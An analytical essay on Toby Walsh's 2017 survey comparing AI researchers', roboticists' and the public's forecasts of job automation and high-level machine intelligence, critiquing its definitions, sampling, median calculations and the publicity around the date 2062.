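# Toby Walsh's 2017 survey of experts and the public on when machines will match humans

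## What was being forecast, and who counted as an expert

Between 20 January and 5 February 2017, Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, surveyed 849 people about which jobs machines would take over in the next two decades, and when computers would do most human professions as well as people do. He counted 200 AI researchers and 101 robotics researchers as experts, and 548 readers of a news article that linked to the questionnaire as non-experts. Asked when there would be an even chance of such a computer, the AI experts gave a median answer of 2061, the robotics experts 2065 and the non-experts 2039.

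Walsh first reported the results in a June 2017 preprint, *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*. The *International Journal of Automation and Computing* published a revised version under the same title online in June 2018 and in print that October (volume 15, pages 633–638). In both versions, Walsh suggests that society may have more time to adapt than the public fears, because the people who build the technology expect it decades later than everyone else does. This argument relies on two assumptions that are open to doubt: that the respondents were all forecasting the same event, and that expertise, rather than the way people came to the survey, explains the gap.

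### Seventy jobs from Oxford

Walsh started from the much-reported estimate in *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. Frey and Osborne worked from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what people in each occupation do. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the descriptions of the 70 occupations they felt most confident about and labelled each 1 if they thought it automatable and 0 if not. Thirty-seven got a 1. They then trained a statistical classifier to predict those labels from nine O\*NET scores, including finger dexterity, originality and negotiation, which they took to measure what is hard for machines to do. The classifier gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. Frey and Osborne counted anything above 0.7 as high risk, and those occupations employed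 47% of the workforce the study covered.

So the famous percentage is based on 70 judgments by a small group of people. Walsh put the same 70 occupations to much larger groups to see whether they agreed.

To address this worry, Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on a random half of the labels and had it predict the other half, a hundred times. It scored 0.894 on average, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork, and they concluded that the choice of the 70 mattered little. But the test only shows that the labels were consistent with one another and with the nine scores. If all the labellers were too optimistic about driving, for example, the same error would appear in both halves of the data, and the test would not detect it.

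The classifier's estimates also sometimes contradicted the labels it was trained on. American Action Forum's *understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence* points to restaurant servers, whom the labellers thought safe but the classifier rated 94% likely to be automatable, and surveyors, whom the labellers thought automatable but the classifier put at 38%. Frey and Osborne expected some of this, since they treated their labels as noisy measurements for the classifier to correct. But the labellers and the classifier can't both be right about restaurant servers, so it was sensible to ask more people.

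Walsh's question differed slightly from Frey and Osborne's. They had asked whether "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" could do a job, given enough data, and labelled a job 1 only if they thought all of its tasks could be automated. Their question included no date, and they only later gave a loose time span of "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Walsh asked which jobs were at risk within two decades. If someone thought that equipment could not drive a taxi in 2013 but would be able to by 2037, they should answer no to Frey and Osborne and yes to Walsh. So even if Walsh's respondents counted a different number of jobs as at risk, that would not show that Frey and Osborne's labels were wrong.

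Frey and Osborne did not predict that 47% of jobs would be lost. They did not account for wages, the price of equipment, regulation or public resistance, and said they were not trying to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated.

### A computer that can do most professions

The survey's last question concerned a larger event, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Walsh defined it as the point when a computer "might be able to carry out most human professions" and do so "at least as well as a typical human". He took the wording almost unchanged from Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which reported a survey of 170 people conducted in 2012 and 2013. The definition becomes less clear when applied to particular machines.

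Walsh's definition requires only most professions, so a system that does the work of accountants, lawyers and technical writers could meet it without being able to mend a pipe. "Most" can be counted by job title or by number of workers. On Frey and Osborne's list, a bare majority is 352 occupations by the first count, and by the second it is a little over 69 million of the 138 million jobs that those occupations covered in 2010. The two counts can give different answers because some occupations employ far more people than others. Müller and Bostrom wrote in hindsight that it might have been better to say what they meant by "most", and whether they had in mind most professions or the professions that most working people do. Some people also keep the word "profession" for law, medicine and the like, and anyone who read it that way would accept a system that could do only desk work. Walsh's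 respondents had just answered seven questions on occupations that included dishwashers and bus drivers as well as dentists, which probably nudged them towards the wider sense, but he did not check how they read the word.

Walsh's definition of HLMI doesn't include cost, so a machine that matches people at ten times the cost of hiring them would qualify. It would not qualify under the definition in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016 and required machines to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Two of Walsh's respondents with identical beliefs about the technology could have given dates years apart if one of them assumed a condition about price. Grace and colleagues are somewhat inconsistent about how the definitions compare. They call Walsh's question almost identical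 to theirs, but elsewhere in the same paper they describe the Müller–Bostrom definition, which Walsh used, as less demanding.

On the plain sense of "able", a machine that could do the work counts even if nobody has installed it. Grace and colleagues told their respondents this explicitly. *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller account from AI Impacts, the research group that helped run the survey, gives the instruction as "Think feasibility, not adoption." Walsh reports no such instruction, and his questions about jobs also involve adoption, since whether a job is "at risk" within twenty years depends on price, law and habit as well as on what a machine can do.

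The comparison with a "typical human" is no clearer. A typical human cannot take out an appendix, so a machine that only matched one at surgery would be useless. Presumably Walsh meant a typical surgeon. One of the experts Müller and Bostrom surveyed wrote to them to object that it was unclear what a typical human was. A later survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), used a more precise standard, machines that are collectively better at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks than the "median human paid to do that task". The word "collectively" also makes clear that separate programs for different professions would count, whereas Walsh left open whether "a computer" had to be a single system.

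The answers still have some value, but some of the spread in the dates may come from respondents picturing different machines. Walsh collected no data that would distinguish this from real disagreement about the speed of progress.

### The three groups

Walsh mostly counted people as experts if they had published a paper at a leading conference. The AI experts had published at AAAI 2015 or IJCAI 2011, two large and selective meetings that cover the whole field of AI. The robotics experts had published at ICRA 2016, the main robotics conference of the engineering association IEEE, or were Fellows of the IEEE's robotics society. These credentials are good evidence that someone does serious technical work, but not that they can forecast well or know what an insurance underwriter's job involves. Grace and colleagues raise the same difficulty about their own respondents, citing a long-term study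 in which political experts predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation. They also give reasons for hope, chiefly that long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware has been surprisingly regular.

Walsh surveyed 101 roboticists. In the preprint, he says that he sent questionnaires to this group until he had at least 100 replies. He left that sentence out of the journal version, which otherwise describes the method the same way. Stopping at a quota is legitimate, but it tends to favour people who reply quickly, and the total of 101 doesn't show how many others ignored the invitation.

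Neither version of Walsh's paper gives a response rate for any of the three groups, although Walsh quotes rates for other surveys, including 31% for Müller and Bostrom's. Grace and colleagues report replies from 352 of the 1,634 authors they contacted, or 21%. They also compared their respondents with a random sample of 399 researchers who had not replied, and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country. That does not rule out bias on things they could not measure, such as strong opinions about AI. Walsh published no comparable check, so readers cannot tell whether researchers with strong views about automation were more likely to answer him.

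The non-experts were recruited through an article Walsh wrote for The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. Its headline was "Know when to fold 'em: AI beats world's top poker players", and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reprinted it on its blog. Walsh begins with Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University that was about to win a 120,000-hand match against four leading professionals, and lists the other games that people have lost to machines since backgammon in 1979. He says AI "is starting to take over from humans" in narrow domains, such as reading mammograms and beating human pilots in dogfights. He asks whether computers will eventually take all the jobs and gives the 47% figure. Then he explains that it came from a small set of hand-labelled jobs and invites readers to help make a better prediction, with a donation to charity as thanks.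 After the invitation, he names four jobs that are "under threat": taxi driver, truck driver, radiographer and poker professional. Readers who finished the article before clicking the survey link would have just read that taxi driver, one of the survey's 70 occupations, was under threat.

Self-selection and priming may both have affected the readers' answers. People who open a story about poker-playing AI and then volunteer for a survey on automation are probably more interested in the subject than their neighbours. They had also just read about a run of machine victories and the Oxford study's 47% figure, which could well have led them to give earlier dates. Either effect would widen the gap that Walsh found between readers and experts. But he also told readers that computers would need a few more years to master poker against several opponents, that the Oxford study had limitations and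 that technology creates jobs as well, which may have had the opposite effect. Nobody measured self-selection or priming, though Walsh could have tested for them by sending the questionnaire to some readers without the article, or by showing the article to some of the experts.

Walsh's demographic figures for the non-experts most likely describe the general audience of The Conversation, and the 548 people who answered may have been different. He puts 36% in Australia, 29% in the United States, 7% in Britain, 4% in Canada and 24% elsewhere. He adds that 85% have at least an undergraduate degree, 59% are under 44, 11% are 65 or older, and 40% report an income of $100,000 or more. But he gives these as figures for "the readers of The Conversation", and none of his eight survey questions covers age, schooling or income. An encyclopedia entry, doc.surf's *the conversation website*, gives the same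 five country percentages for the whole site's readership in 2018. In either case, a well-off readership of graduates does not represent the public, although Walsh labels this group "Public" in the journal's graphs.

Even the number 548 is not entirely certain. Walsh counts 473 non-experts in his table of answers about jobs, and AI Impacts' summary page, *Walsh 2017 survey*, notes that the difference is unexplained. Perhaps 75 readers left the job questions unfinished. If so, it would be useful to know how many of them reached the HLMI question, which came last.

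### The eight questions

Each of the first seven questions listed ten occupations in random order, with a link to a description of each, and respondents marked which ones were at risk. Walsh filled the first question with the five occupations that Frey and Osborne's classifier ranked most at risk and the five it ranked least at risk. The second question had the next five from each end, and so on towards the middle.

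Readers can rebuild the lists from the ranking in Frey and Osborne's appendix. The first list contrasted insurance underwriters, data entry keyers, loan officers, credit analysts and claims adjusters with physicians, dentists, social service managers, preschool teachers and clergy. By the seventh list, little of this contrast remained. Economists, cost estimators and motorboat operators appeared alongside bus drivers, maids and dishwashers, and the classifier's probabilities ranged only from 0.43 to 0.77. Walsh wanted an easy start so that people would not give up early and would get some practice before the harder judgments.

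The layout may have nudged respondents towards marking half the jobs, whatever they believed. Every page listed five jobs from the risky end and five from the safe end, and on the early pages it was obvious which were which. A respondent who got used to marking half of each page would mark 35 of the 70 jobs without having thought about the total. Frey and Osborne's own labels are split almost as evenly, with five, five, four, five and five jobs marked automatable on the first five pages, then six and seven on the last two. But respondents were free to mark all ten jobs or none, and Walsh did not try another layout, such as ten jobs drawn at random for each page, so the survey cannot show whether the layout had this effect.

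In the eighth question, respondents estimated when there would be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that HLMI exists. For each probability, they chose from 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, after 2100 and never.

By that point they had judged 70 separate jobs, which may have affected their answers. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, people asked directly about HLMI gave a 50% chance of it within 40 years, while people asked first about several particular occupations, and then about the automation of all occupations, gave a 50% chance of that within 90 years. The two groups' questions were also worded differently, so the result does not isolate the effect of order. All three of Walsh's groups answered in the same order, so order is unlikely to explain the gap between experts and readers. It could, however, have made everyone's dates later, which matters when comparing them with dates from people who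 were not first asked about a list of jobs.

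## What the answers were, and what the medians mean

Experts and readers gave fairly similar dates for a small chance of HLMI and very different ones for near-certainty. Walsh reported these median dates, the years that split each group's answers in half:

| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
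| Non-experts | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The AI experts' median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI are 9, 22 and 49 years later than the readers', and the roboticists' are 7, 26 and 58 years later. Walsh says experts typically put HLMI "several decades" further away, which somewhat exaggerates the gap for the 50% dates and is wrong for the 10% dates.

The experts were also less certain. The readers' medians span 34 years, from 2026 to 2060, while the AI experts' span 74 years and the roboticists' 85. An AI expert who gave the median answers would see a 10% chance of machines matching people at most professions by 2035, only 18 years after the survey and four years before the readers' median date for an even chance. That weakens Walsh's suggestion that society may have more time than the public fears.

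A median date describes a group, not each person in it. Someone whose 50% date is 2061 thinks HLMI is as likely to arrive by then as to arrive later or never, which is different from predicting that it will arrive in 2061. Walsh also took each median separately, so the person with the median 10% date may be far from the median for the 90% date. Possibly no one gave all three answers in any row of the table.

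Walsh's wording of the question probably made everyone's dates earlier. He gave respondents probabilities and asked for years. Giving them years and asking for probabilities should produce the same forecasts, but it doesn't. In the 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress*, machine-learning researchers who had to supply years gave timelines 57% shorter than those who had to supply probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a difference in the same direction. If the 57% difference also applied to Walsh's AI experts, which nobody has tested, their date for an even chance would move from 2061 to about 2119, or from 44 years away to about 102. All three of his groups answered the same version, so the wording does not explain why their forecasts differed.

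### How eight options became a single year

The options went straight from 2050 to 2075, so no respondent could have chosen 2061. To get a median, Walsh calculated, for each date, the share of the group that chose that date or an earlier one. He then found the two dates between which this share passed 50% and interpolated between them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 44% of a group answers 2050 or earlier and 62% answers 2075 or earlier. The halfway point lies 6 percentage points into an 18-point step, or a third of the way. A third of the 25 years between 2050 and 2075 is a little over eight, so the median is about 2058:

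2050 + 25 × (50 − 44) / (62 − 44) ≈ 2058

By this method, a median of 2061 or 2065 means the middle respondent ticked 2075. The middle AI expert and the middle roboticist therefore gave the same answer for an even chance of HLMI. The four-year gap between their groups' medians comes from differences in how many people ticked the earlier options. The middle reader ticked 2040.

The calculation assumes that people who ticked 2075 expected HLMI at dates spread evenly between 2050 and 2075. But somebody who expected it in about 2080 might have ticked 2075 as the nearest option. If everyone chose the nearest option, the people who ticked 2075 expected HLMI between mid-2062 and mid-2087, and the AI experts' median becomes about 2073. The readers' median moves less, from 2039 to 2044, because the options around 2040 are closer together. Walsh's method may therefore understate the gap between the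 two groups.

Walsh gives no margin of error for the dates. In a sample of 101, chance can easily move a percentage by ten points. If both percentages in the invented example were ten points lower, the median would be 2072 instead of 2058. The four-year difference between AI and robotics experts is far too small to distinguish from chance in samples of this size.

### Dates past the end of the scale

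The experts' 90% dates, 2109 and 2118, have a more serious problem. Both medians fall among people who ticked "after 2100", an option with no end date. Interpolation needs an end date, so Walsh must have assumed one, but he does not state it in either version of his paper.

Walsh may have continued the 25-year steps and assumed an end date of 2125. In that case, the AI experts' median of 2109 lies 36% of the way from 2100 to the end date, and the roboticists' median of 2118 lies 72% of the way. If he had chosen 2200 instead, the same answers would have produced medians of 2136 for the AI experts and 2172 for the roboticists. The gap between the two groups would have grown from 9 years to 36, and the gap between the AI experts and the readers from 49 years to 76.

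Interpolation is a normal way to get a median from grouped answers, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *2020 ACS Subject Definitions*, a guide to its large household survey, describes it. But when a median rent falls in the open-ended top group, the Bureau's data website shows "$3,500+" instead of an exact amount. By that convention, both expert groups' 90% dates would be "after 2100", which is all the answers support. The readers' 2060 avoids this problem because it lies between two dates on the list.

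Walsh named a later book, *2062*, after the year by which the experts gave machines an even chance of matching humans. A review on Mal Warwick on Books quotes the book's date for a 90% chance as 2112. Averaging the two expert groups' medians, weighted by group size, gives 2062 and 2112, so Walsh presumably combined them in some way. The 2112 date still depends on the unstated end date.

Walsh apparently counted "never" answers when he worked out the medians, since his graphs show "never" as the last point on each curve. Müller and Bostrom let respondents pick any single year from 2012 to 5000 but left "never" answers out of their medians. Only 7 of their 170 respondents answered "never" for the 50% date, but 28 did for the 90% date. Counting those 28 would have moved the 90% median to the year by which 60% of the dated answers fell, which is probably later than the 2075 they reported. Comparisons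 between the two surveys are therefore safer for the 50% dates than for the 90% dates.

### How many jobs were at risk

The questions about jobs produced firmer numbers, because each of the 70 occupations needed only a yes or a no.

| Group | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | 95% confidence interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 29.0 | 29 | 10.1 | 27.0 to 31.0 |
| AI experts | 31.1 | 33 | 10.8 | 29.6 to 32.6 |
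| Non-experts | 36.5 | 37 | 10.9 | 35.6 to 37.5 |

Walsh compared the means with t-tests, which set the difference between two averages against the spread of the answers. The p-value was below 0.0001 for the comparison between each expert group and the readers, so samples would almost never differ by this much if the populations had the same mean. The p-value was 0.096 for the comparison between the two expert groups, so a difference that large would occur in about one in ten pairs of samples even if roboticists and AI researchers marked the same number of jobs on average. This does not show that the two groups agree, because on Walsh's figures the true difference could plausibly be anything from zero to four or five jobs.

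The low p-values mostly reflect the size of the samples. The readers' mean is about 0.5 standard deviations above the AI experts' and 0.7 above the roboticists', so the groups overlap a lot. If the counts roughly follow a bell curve, a random reader would mark more jobs than a random AI expert about 64% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

Even the roboticists, the most cautious group, expected a great deal of automation. They marked 41% of the jobs on average, compared with 44% for the AI experts and 52% for the readers. Walsh acknowledges this, but his emphasis on expert caution makes it easy to miss.

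He also points out that the readers' median of 37 is exactly the number of jobs that Frey and Osborne labelled automatable. The match is weak evidence that the labels were right, because two people can each mark 37 of the 70 jobs and have only four in common. Checking the labels would require the share of respondents who marked each occupation, and Walsh published those shares for only a few. His paper therefore doesn't show how many of the labels a majority of his experts would have reversed.

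After rounding, the readers' confidence interval fits either 548 or 473 respondents to the job questions, so it can't show which number is right. Walsh also doesn't say how many people's answers the median dates are based on. A second discrepancy is that the AI experts' interval begins at 29.6 in the text and 29.9 in the table. With 200 people and a standard deviation of 10.8, the margin is 1.5 jobs on either side of 31.1, which gives 29.6. Both discrepancies appear in the preprint and the journal version, and neither affects the main results.

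### The jobs they disagreed about

For the journal version, Walsh added a section on the occupations where experts and readers differed most. The percentages below are the shares of each group that marked the job as at risk. He combined the AI and robotics experts into one group. The last two columns come from *The Future of Employment*, where a label of 1 means automatable.

| Occupation | Experts | Non-experts | Hand label | Classifier's probability |
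|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist | 12% | 39% | 0 | 0.43 |
| Electrical engineer | 6% | 33% | 0 | 0.10 |
| Technical writer | 31% | 54% | 1 | 0.89 |
| Civil engineer | 6% | 30% | 0 | 0.02 |

Walsh sides with the experts on all four. He finds it ironic that economists top the list, since they have often been the loudest in warning about technological unemployment. He doubts that they should worry much about their own jobs, even if machines take over parts of them. He expects only a few electrical engineering tasks, such as technical drawing, to be automated soon, and not designing instruments or coordinating manufacturing. He thinks much the same of civil engineering. He disagrees with Frey and Osborne's label for technical writers, and with most of the readers. He says programs could already write short news reports but had "a long way to go" before they could write long technical documents.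 He wrote this before large language models could draft such documents.

He supports these judgments with US Bureau of Labor forecasts that employment would grow over the next decade, by 5–9% for economists and electrical engineers and by 10–14% for technical writers and civil engineers. These forecasts are weak evidence of what machines will be able to do in twenty years, because they cover only ten and because employment depends on demand for the work as well as on technology.

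Chance cannot plausibly explain gaps of 23 to 27 percentage points in samples this large. Walsh names four more occupations with gaps of around 20 points: law clerks, lawyers, physicians and surgeons, and market research analysts and marketing specialists, whom Frey and Osborne count as one occupation. On average, the experts as a whole marked about six fewer jobs than the readers. These four occupations and the four in the table, eight of the 70 in total, account for roughly 30% of that difference.

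All eight are desk jobs or professions that require long training. None is a driving, factory or cleaning job, although the list of 70 had many of those. The experts may have understood engineering and analysis better than the readers did, and known how much of the work was hard to automate. But they were also judging work close to their own. Some of the roboticists were Fellows of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, and people may be slow to believe that a machine could soon do what they do. The survey can't be used to separate the effect of knowledge from that of loyalty to one's profession.

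### Early dates and long lists of jobs

People who gave earlier 50% dates for HLMI also tended to mark more jobs as at risk, as Walsh shows in a graph of the average number of jobs marked by people who chose each date. The graph does not establish his further claim that the experts' caution about jobs "can be explained by" their expectation that HLMI is further off.

The trend line combines all three groups. Readers gave earlier dates and marked more jobs as at risk of automation than experts did, so the line would slope downward even if the two answers were unrelated within each group. Walsh could have ruled this out by drawing a separate line for each group.

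The two questions also overlap in meaning. Somebody who has just marked 50 of 70 jobs as at risk by 2037 would find it awkward to put HLMI in 2100. The readers' averages are consistent with each other: they marked just over half of the jobs as at risk within twenty years and gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 22 years. Since the jobs came first in the questionnaire, any influence of one answer on the other probably ran from jobs to dates, the reverse of Walsh's explanation. It may also be that neither belief influences the other, and that people with a general enthusiasm for new technology tend both to give early dates and to mark many jobs.

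Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang came close to testing whether beliefs about AI's arrival drive beliefs about jobs. They randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to a control group or to read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about their own jobs but did not meaningfully change when they expected job losses to happen. This counts a little against the idea that beliefs about AI's arrival drive beliefs about jobs, at least among the public. But people can read a forecast without believing it, and Menon and Zhang did not study the AI and robotics researchers whose caution Walsh was trying to explain.

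## Whether Bostrom's survey asked the wrong people

Walsh reused Müller and Bostrom's question partly because he distrusted their results. Their respondents' median dates for HLMI were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. Walsh pointed out that many of those respondents worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the attempt to build a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. He conjectured that other AI and robotics researchers would be more cautious. His own experts were more cautious, giving dates of 2061 and 2065 for a 50% chance. But Müller and Bostrom also published medians for each group they surveyed, and on those figures the AGI researchers account for less than half of the difference between the two surveys.

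### Four groups and 170 answers

Müller and Bostrom, both then at Oxford, contacted about 550 people between November 2012 and May 2013. These were people who had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at two AGI conferences in Oxford, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most-cited living AI authors. Müller and Bostrom told them that Bostrom would use the results in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book about machines that far surpass people.

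| Group | Replies | Response rate | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

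Anyone who belonged to two groups filled in the form once but counted in both, so slightly fewer than 170 people may have answered.

AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list of such polls that the group has kept updating, instead gives 2022, 2040 and 2075 for the most-cited authors, which are the medians for all 170 answers. The list has the right dates for the other three groups, so this is almost certainly a copying error. It weakens Walsh's case by hiding the ten-year difference between the most-cited authors and the AGI researchers.

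### Walsh's argument

Walsh doesn't number his steps, but his argument runs roughly like this:

1. Of the 170 respondents, 72 came from the AGI conferences and only 29 were leading AI researchers.
2. AGI researchers are predisposed to expect HLMI early.
3. AI and robotics researchers who do not work on AGI expect it later.
4. The later dates are the better guide.
5. So society may have more time to adapt than the public fears, and researchers should dampen expectations.

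Walsh's head-count is right, and he could have used it to make a stronger argument. AGI researchers were 20% of the people Müller and Bostrom invited but gave 42% of the answers. Walsh mentions this group's high response rate as a sign of enthusiasm, but he reports no response rates for his own three groups.

Walsh's complaint that only 29 respondents were leading researchers is weaker, because he held his own survey to a lower standard. A single paper at the right conference was enough to qualify someone as an expert. The Greek association admits only published AI researchers, and Müller and Bostrom say the vast majority of the AGI participants did technical work. Most people from the philosophy conference did not, but they were hardly enthusiasts. Müller and Bostrom describe them as often critical of claims that progress would be easy, and a keynote speaker there was Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher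 who had attacked such claims since the 1960s.

Walsh's claim that AGI researchers lean towards early dates is better supported. Müller and Bostrom themselves wrote that the group "appears already biased". AI Impacts suggests this is because people who expect a project to succeed soon are more likely to join it, and because people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. It says the respondents to an earlier poll at a 2009 AGI conference were expert but "probably highly selected for being optimistic".

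AI Impacts also gives a counterargument that Walsh leaves out. AGI researchers work on the problem closest to human-level AI, so they probably have the most relevant expertise. Someone who builds software to read mammograms may be less biased about general intelligence, but may also have thought about it much less.

AI Impacts applies the same reasoning to AI researchers as a whole, expecting them to be both better informed and more optimistic than outsiders. Walsh's results don't fit the expectation of optimism, because his AI experts put an even chance of HLMI 22 years later than his readers did. Working on narrower AI problems may not make people optimistic about HLMI, or the readers who volunteered may have been even more optimistic than the researchers. Either way, closeness to the technology isn't enough to decide which group's dates to discount.

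### Without the AGI researchers

The simplest way to test Walsh's complaint is to remove the AGI group. The median of combined groups must fall within the range of their separate medians, so the other 98 answers must have a median date between 2048 and 2050 for an even chance. That is 8 to 10 years later than the median with the AGI researchers included, but still 11 to 13 years earlier than the 2061 given by Walsh's AI experts. Müller and Bostrom excluded seven "never" answers from these medians, probably too few to change the result much.

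Walsh also notes that Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave dates closest to those of his non-experts, but this is nearly as true of the 29 respondents he accepts as leading experts. Their date for an even chance was 2050, halfway between his non-experts' 2039 and his AI experts' 2061. Their date for a 10% chance was 2024, earlier than even the non-experts' 2026, and their date for a 90% chance was 2070, much closer to the non-experts' 2060 than to the AI experts' 2109.

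Random variation could explain much of the remaining gap in the dates for a 50% chance. Suppose a quarter of Walsh's AI experts chose 2075. Under his interpolation method, a median of 2061 would then mean that 39% chose 2050 or earlier, 11 percentage points short of half. In a group of 29, 11 points is about three people.

The questionnaires also differed in ways that probably made Walsh's dates later. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", but Walsh reports no such instruction. Walsh's respondents also judged 70 occupations before giving dates, while Müller and Bostrom's only picked promising research approaches from a list.

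The four years between the surveys may also matter. The most-cited authors put an even chance 37 years away and Walsh's AI experts put it 44 years away, a gap of seven years, compared with eleven in calendar dates. Müller and Bostrom remark that predictions tend to cluster about 25 years ahead, regardless of when they are made. If people do predict a fixed number of years ahead, part of the difference in dates just reflects the later survey. Walsh, however, thought that recent advances in deep learning might lead people to predict earlier dates.

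There is still decent evidence that mainstream researchers expect HLMI later than AGI researchers do. The Greek researchers and the most-cited authors both put an even chance of HLMI ten years later than the AGI group did. AI Impacts' 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers also gave a median of about 2061, though for a stricter definition. Müller and Bostrom add results from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College that many prominent AI researchers attended. Asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 50 of 123 people said in more than 50 years and another 50 said never. That is a much harder test than doing most professions, so the answers support the direction of the difference Walsh claims more than its size.

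People who thought HLMI unlikely may also have ignored Müller and Bostrom's invitation. Dreyfus refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". To check whether sceptics had stayed away, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, but got only three more answers, too few to settle the question. Two respondents from the most-cited group gave dates for an even chance of HLMI about 25 years earlier than that group's median, and one from the philosophy conference gave a date 55 years later than the conference median.

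### Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, had already tried to test Bostrom's figures on a more distinguished group. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AAAI, the professional association for AI researchers, sent an anonymous question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows in March 2016. Eighty (41%) replied, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

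Etzioni asked when "we will achieve Superintelligence", using Bostrom's definition of an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. None of the Fellows chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never.

These answers are hard to compare with Walsh's or Müller and Bostrom's. Superintelligence requires far more than matching a typical worker, and Etzioni did not ask for a probability, so one Fellow might have given the earliest plausible date and another a date they felt sure of. "More than 25 years" could also mean either 2042 or 2500. Walsh makes similar objections. He says the results look similar to Müller and Bostrom's if Etzioni's question is read as asking for a 90% date, but he warns against concluding much from that.

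Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that the two polls agreed. More than half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents thought it would take more than 25 years to reach even a 50% chance of human-level AI, so most people with similar views would also have put superintelligence more than 25 years away. That seems right, and it means Etzioni's options were too coarse to detect the difference he was looking for. The quarter of the Fellows who answered "never" are better evidence of scepticism. Only 4% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents answered "never" for a 50% chance of human-level AI, though Etzioni had asked about superintelligence, which is harder to achieve.

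### Whether later dates are a better guide

Even if mainstream researchers do give later dates, those dates aren't necessarily more accurate. Walsh's best support for his experts' caution is his 2018 observation that AI and robotics still struggled with manipulating objects, common-sense reasoning and understanding language. Researchers were well placed to know this, but Walsh offers no evidence that they could predict how long these problems would take to solve.

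A 1972 poll gives Walsh's view a little support. The AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. According to AI Impacts, fewer than a third expected this by 1992, and they were wrong. The more cautious answers held up better, but this is only one poll.

Bostrom thought the dates in his survey were somewhat early. Dafoe and Russell quote him as saying the medians "do not have enough probability mass on later arrival dates". Müller and Bostrom also wrote that they wanted to measure opinion, not produce "well-founded predictions". So Bostrom and Walsh disagreed less about timing than Walsh's criticism of the sample might suggest.

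Later predicted dates also don't necessarily mean we have more time to prepare. Walsh worried that public enthusiasm would run ahead of the technology and lead to another "AI winter", a period when funding collapses after disappointed hopes. That is a reason for researchers to be careful about what they promise, but it doesn't justify governments preparing more slowly, since people can lose their jobs long before a computer can do most professions. Dafoe and Russell similarly say we shouldn't ignore catastrophic risks just because most experts think they are more than 25 years away.

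### How an even chance became a date

Walsh titled his 2018 book *2062*, after the experts' combined date for an even chance that machines would match humans. The survey equally supported their dates for a 10% chance, 2034, and a 90% chance, 2112, either of which would have left readers with a very different impression. Walsh told the interviewer Michael Brooks that he settled on 2062 when he realised that his daughter would be as old that year as he was at the time.

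Most of the publicity left out the probability. UNSW, Walsh's university, ran the headline "AI will match human intelligence by 2062 claims UNSW expert". An Indian news agency picked up the story, and Business Standard's *AI will match human intelligence by 2062* reported that an expert had predicted machines would match people's creativity and emotional intelligence in less than 50 years. Walsh had asked his respondents when machines would match humans at professions, and they gave that only an even chance by 2062.

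The blurb for *2062* on the website of Boffins Books, an Australian bookseller, also wrongly says that the majority of leading experts believe "we will have built machines as intelligent as us" by 2062. Only about half of the experts gave even a 50% chance of this happening by then. In an endorsement on Apple Books, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson also presents 2062 as the experts' answer to when machines will surpass people in "all forms of general intelligence".

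Walsh has also been imprecise about this. In Cosmos, he said his colleagues' median answer for when machines would match humans "in all of their abilities" was 2062. They might well have given a later date if he had asked about all abilities, because a machine could carry out most professions while lacking many human abilities.

### The separate question of a singularity

Walsh is also known for doubting that there will be a technological singularity, but this is separate from his case about dates. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, defines the singularity as the point when a machine can redesign itself to become more intelligent, after which its intelligence grows exponentially and soon far exceeds ours. His objections concern that runaway growth. For example, a system might keep improving itself for ever and still stay below a fixed limit. If its first improvement adds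 half of its original intelligence and each later one adds half as much as the one before, it will never become more than twice as intelligent as it began.

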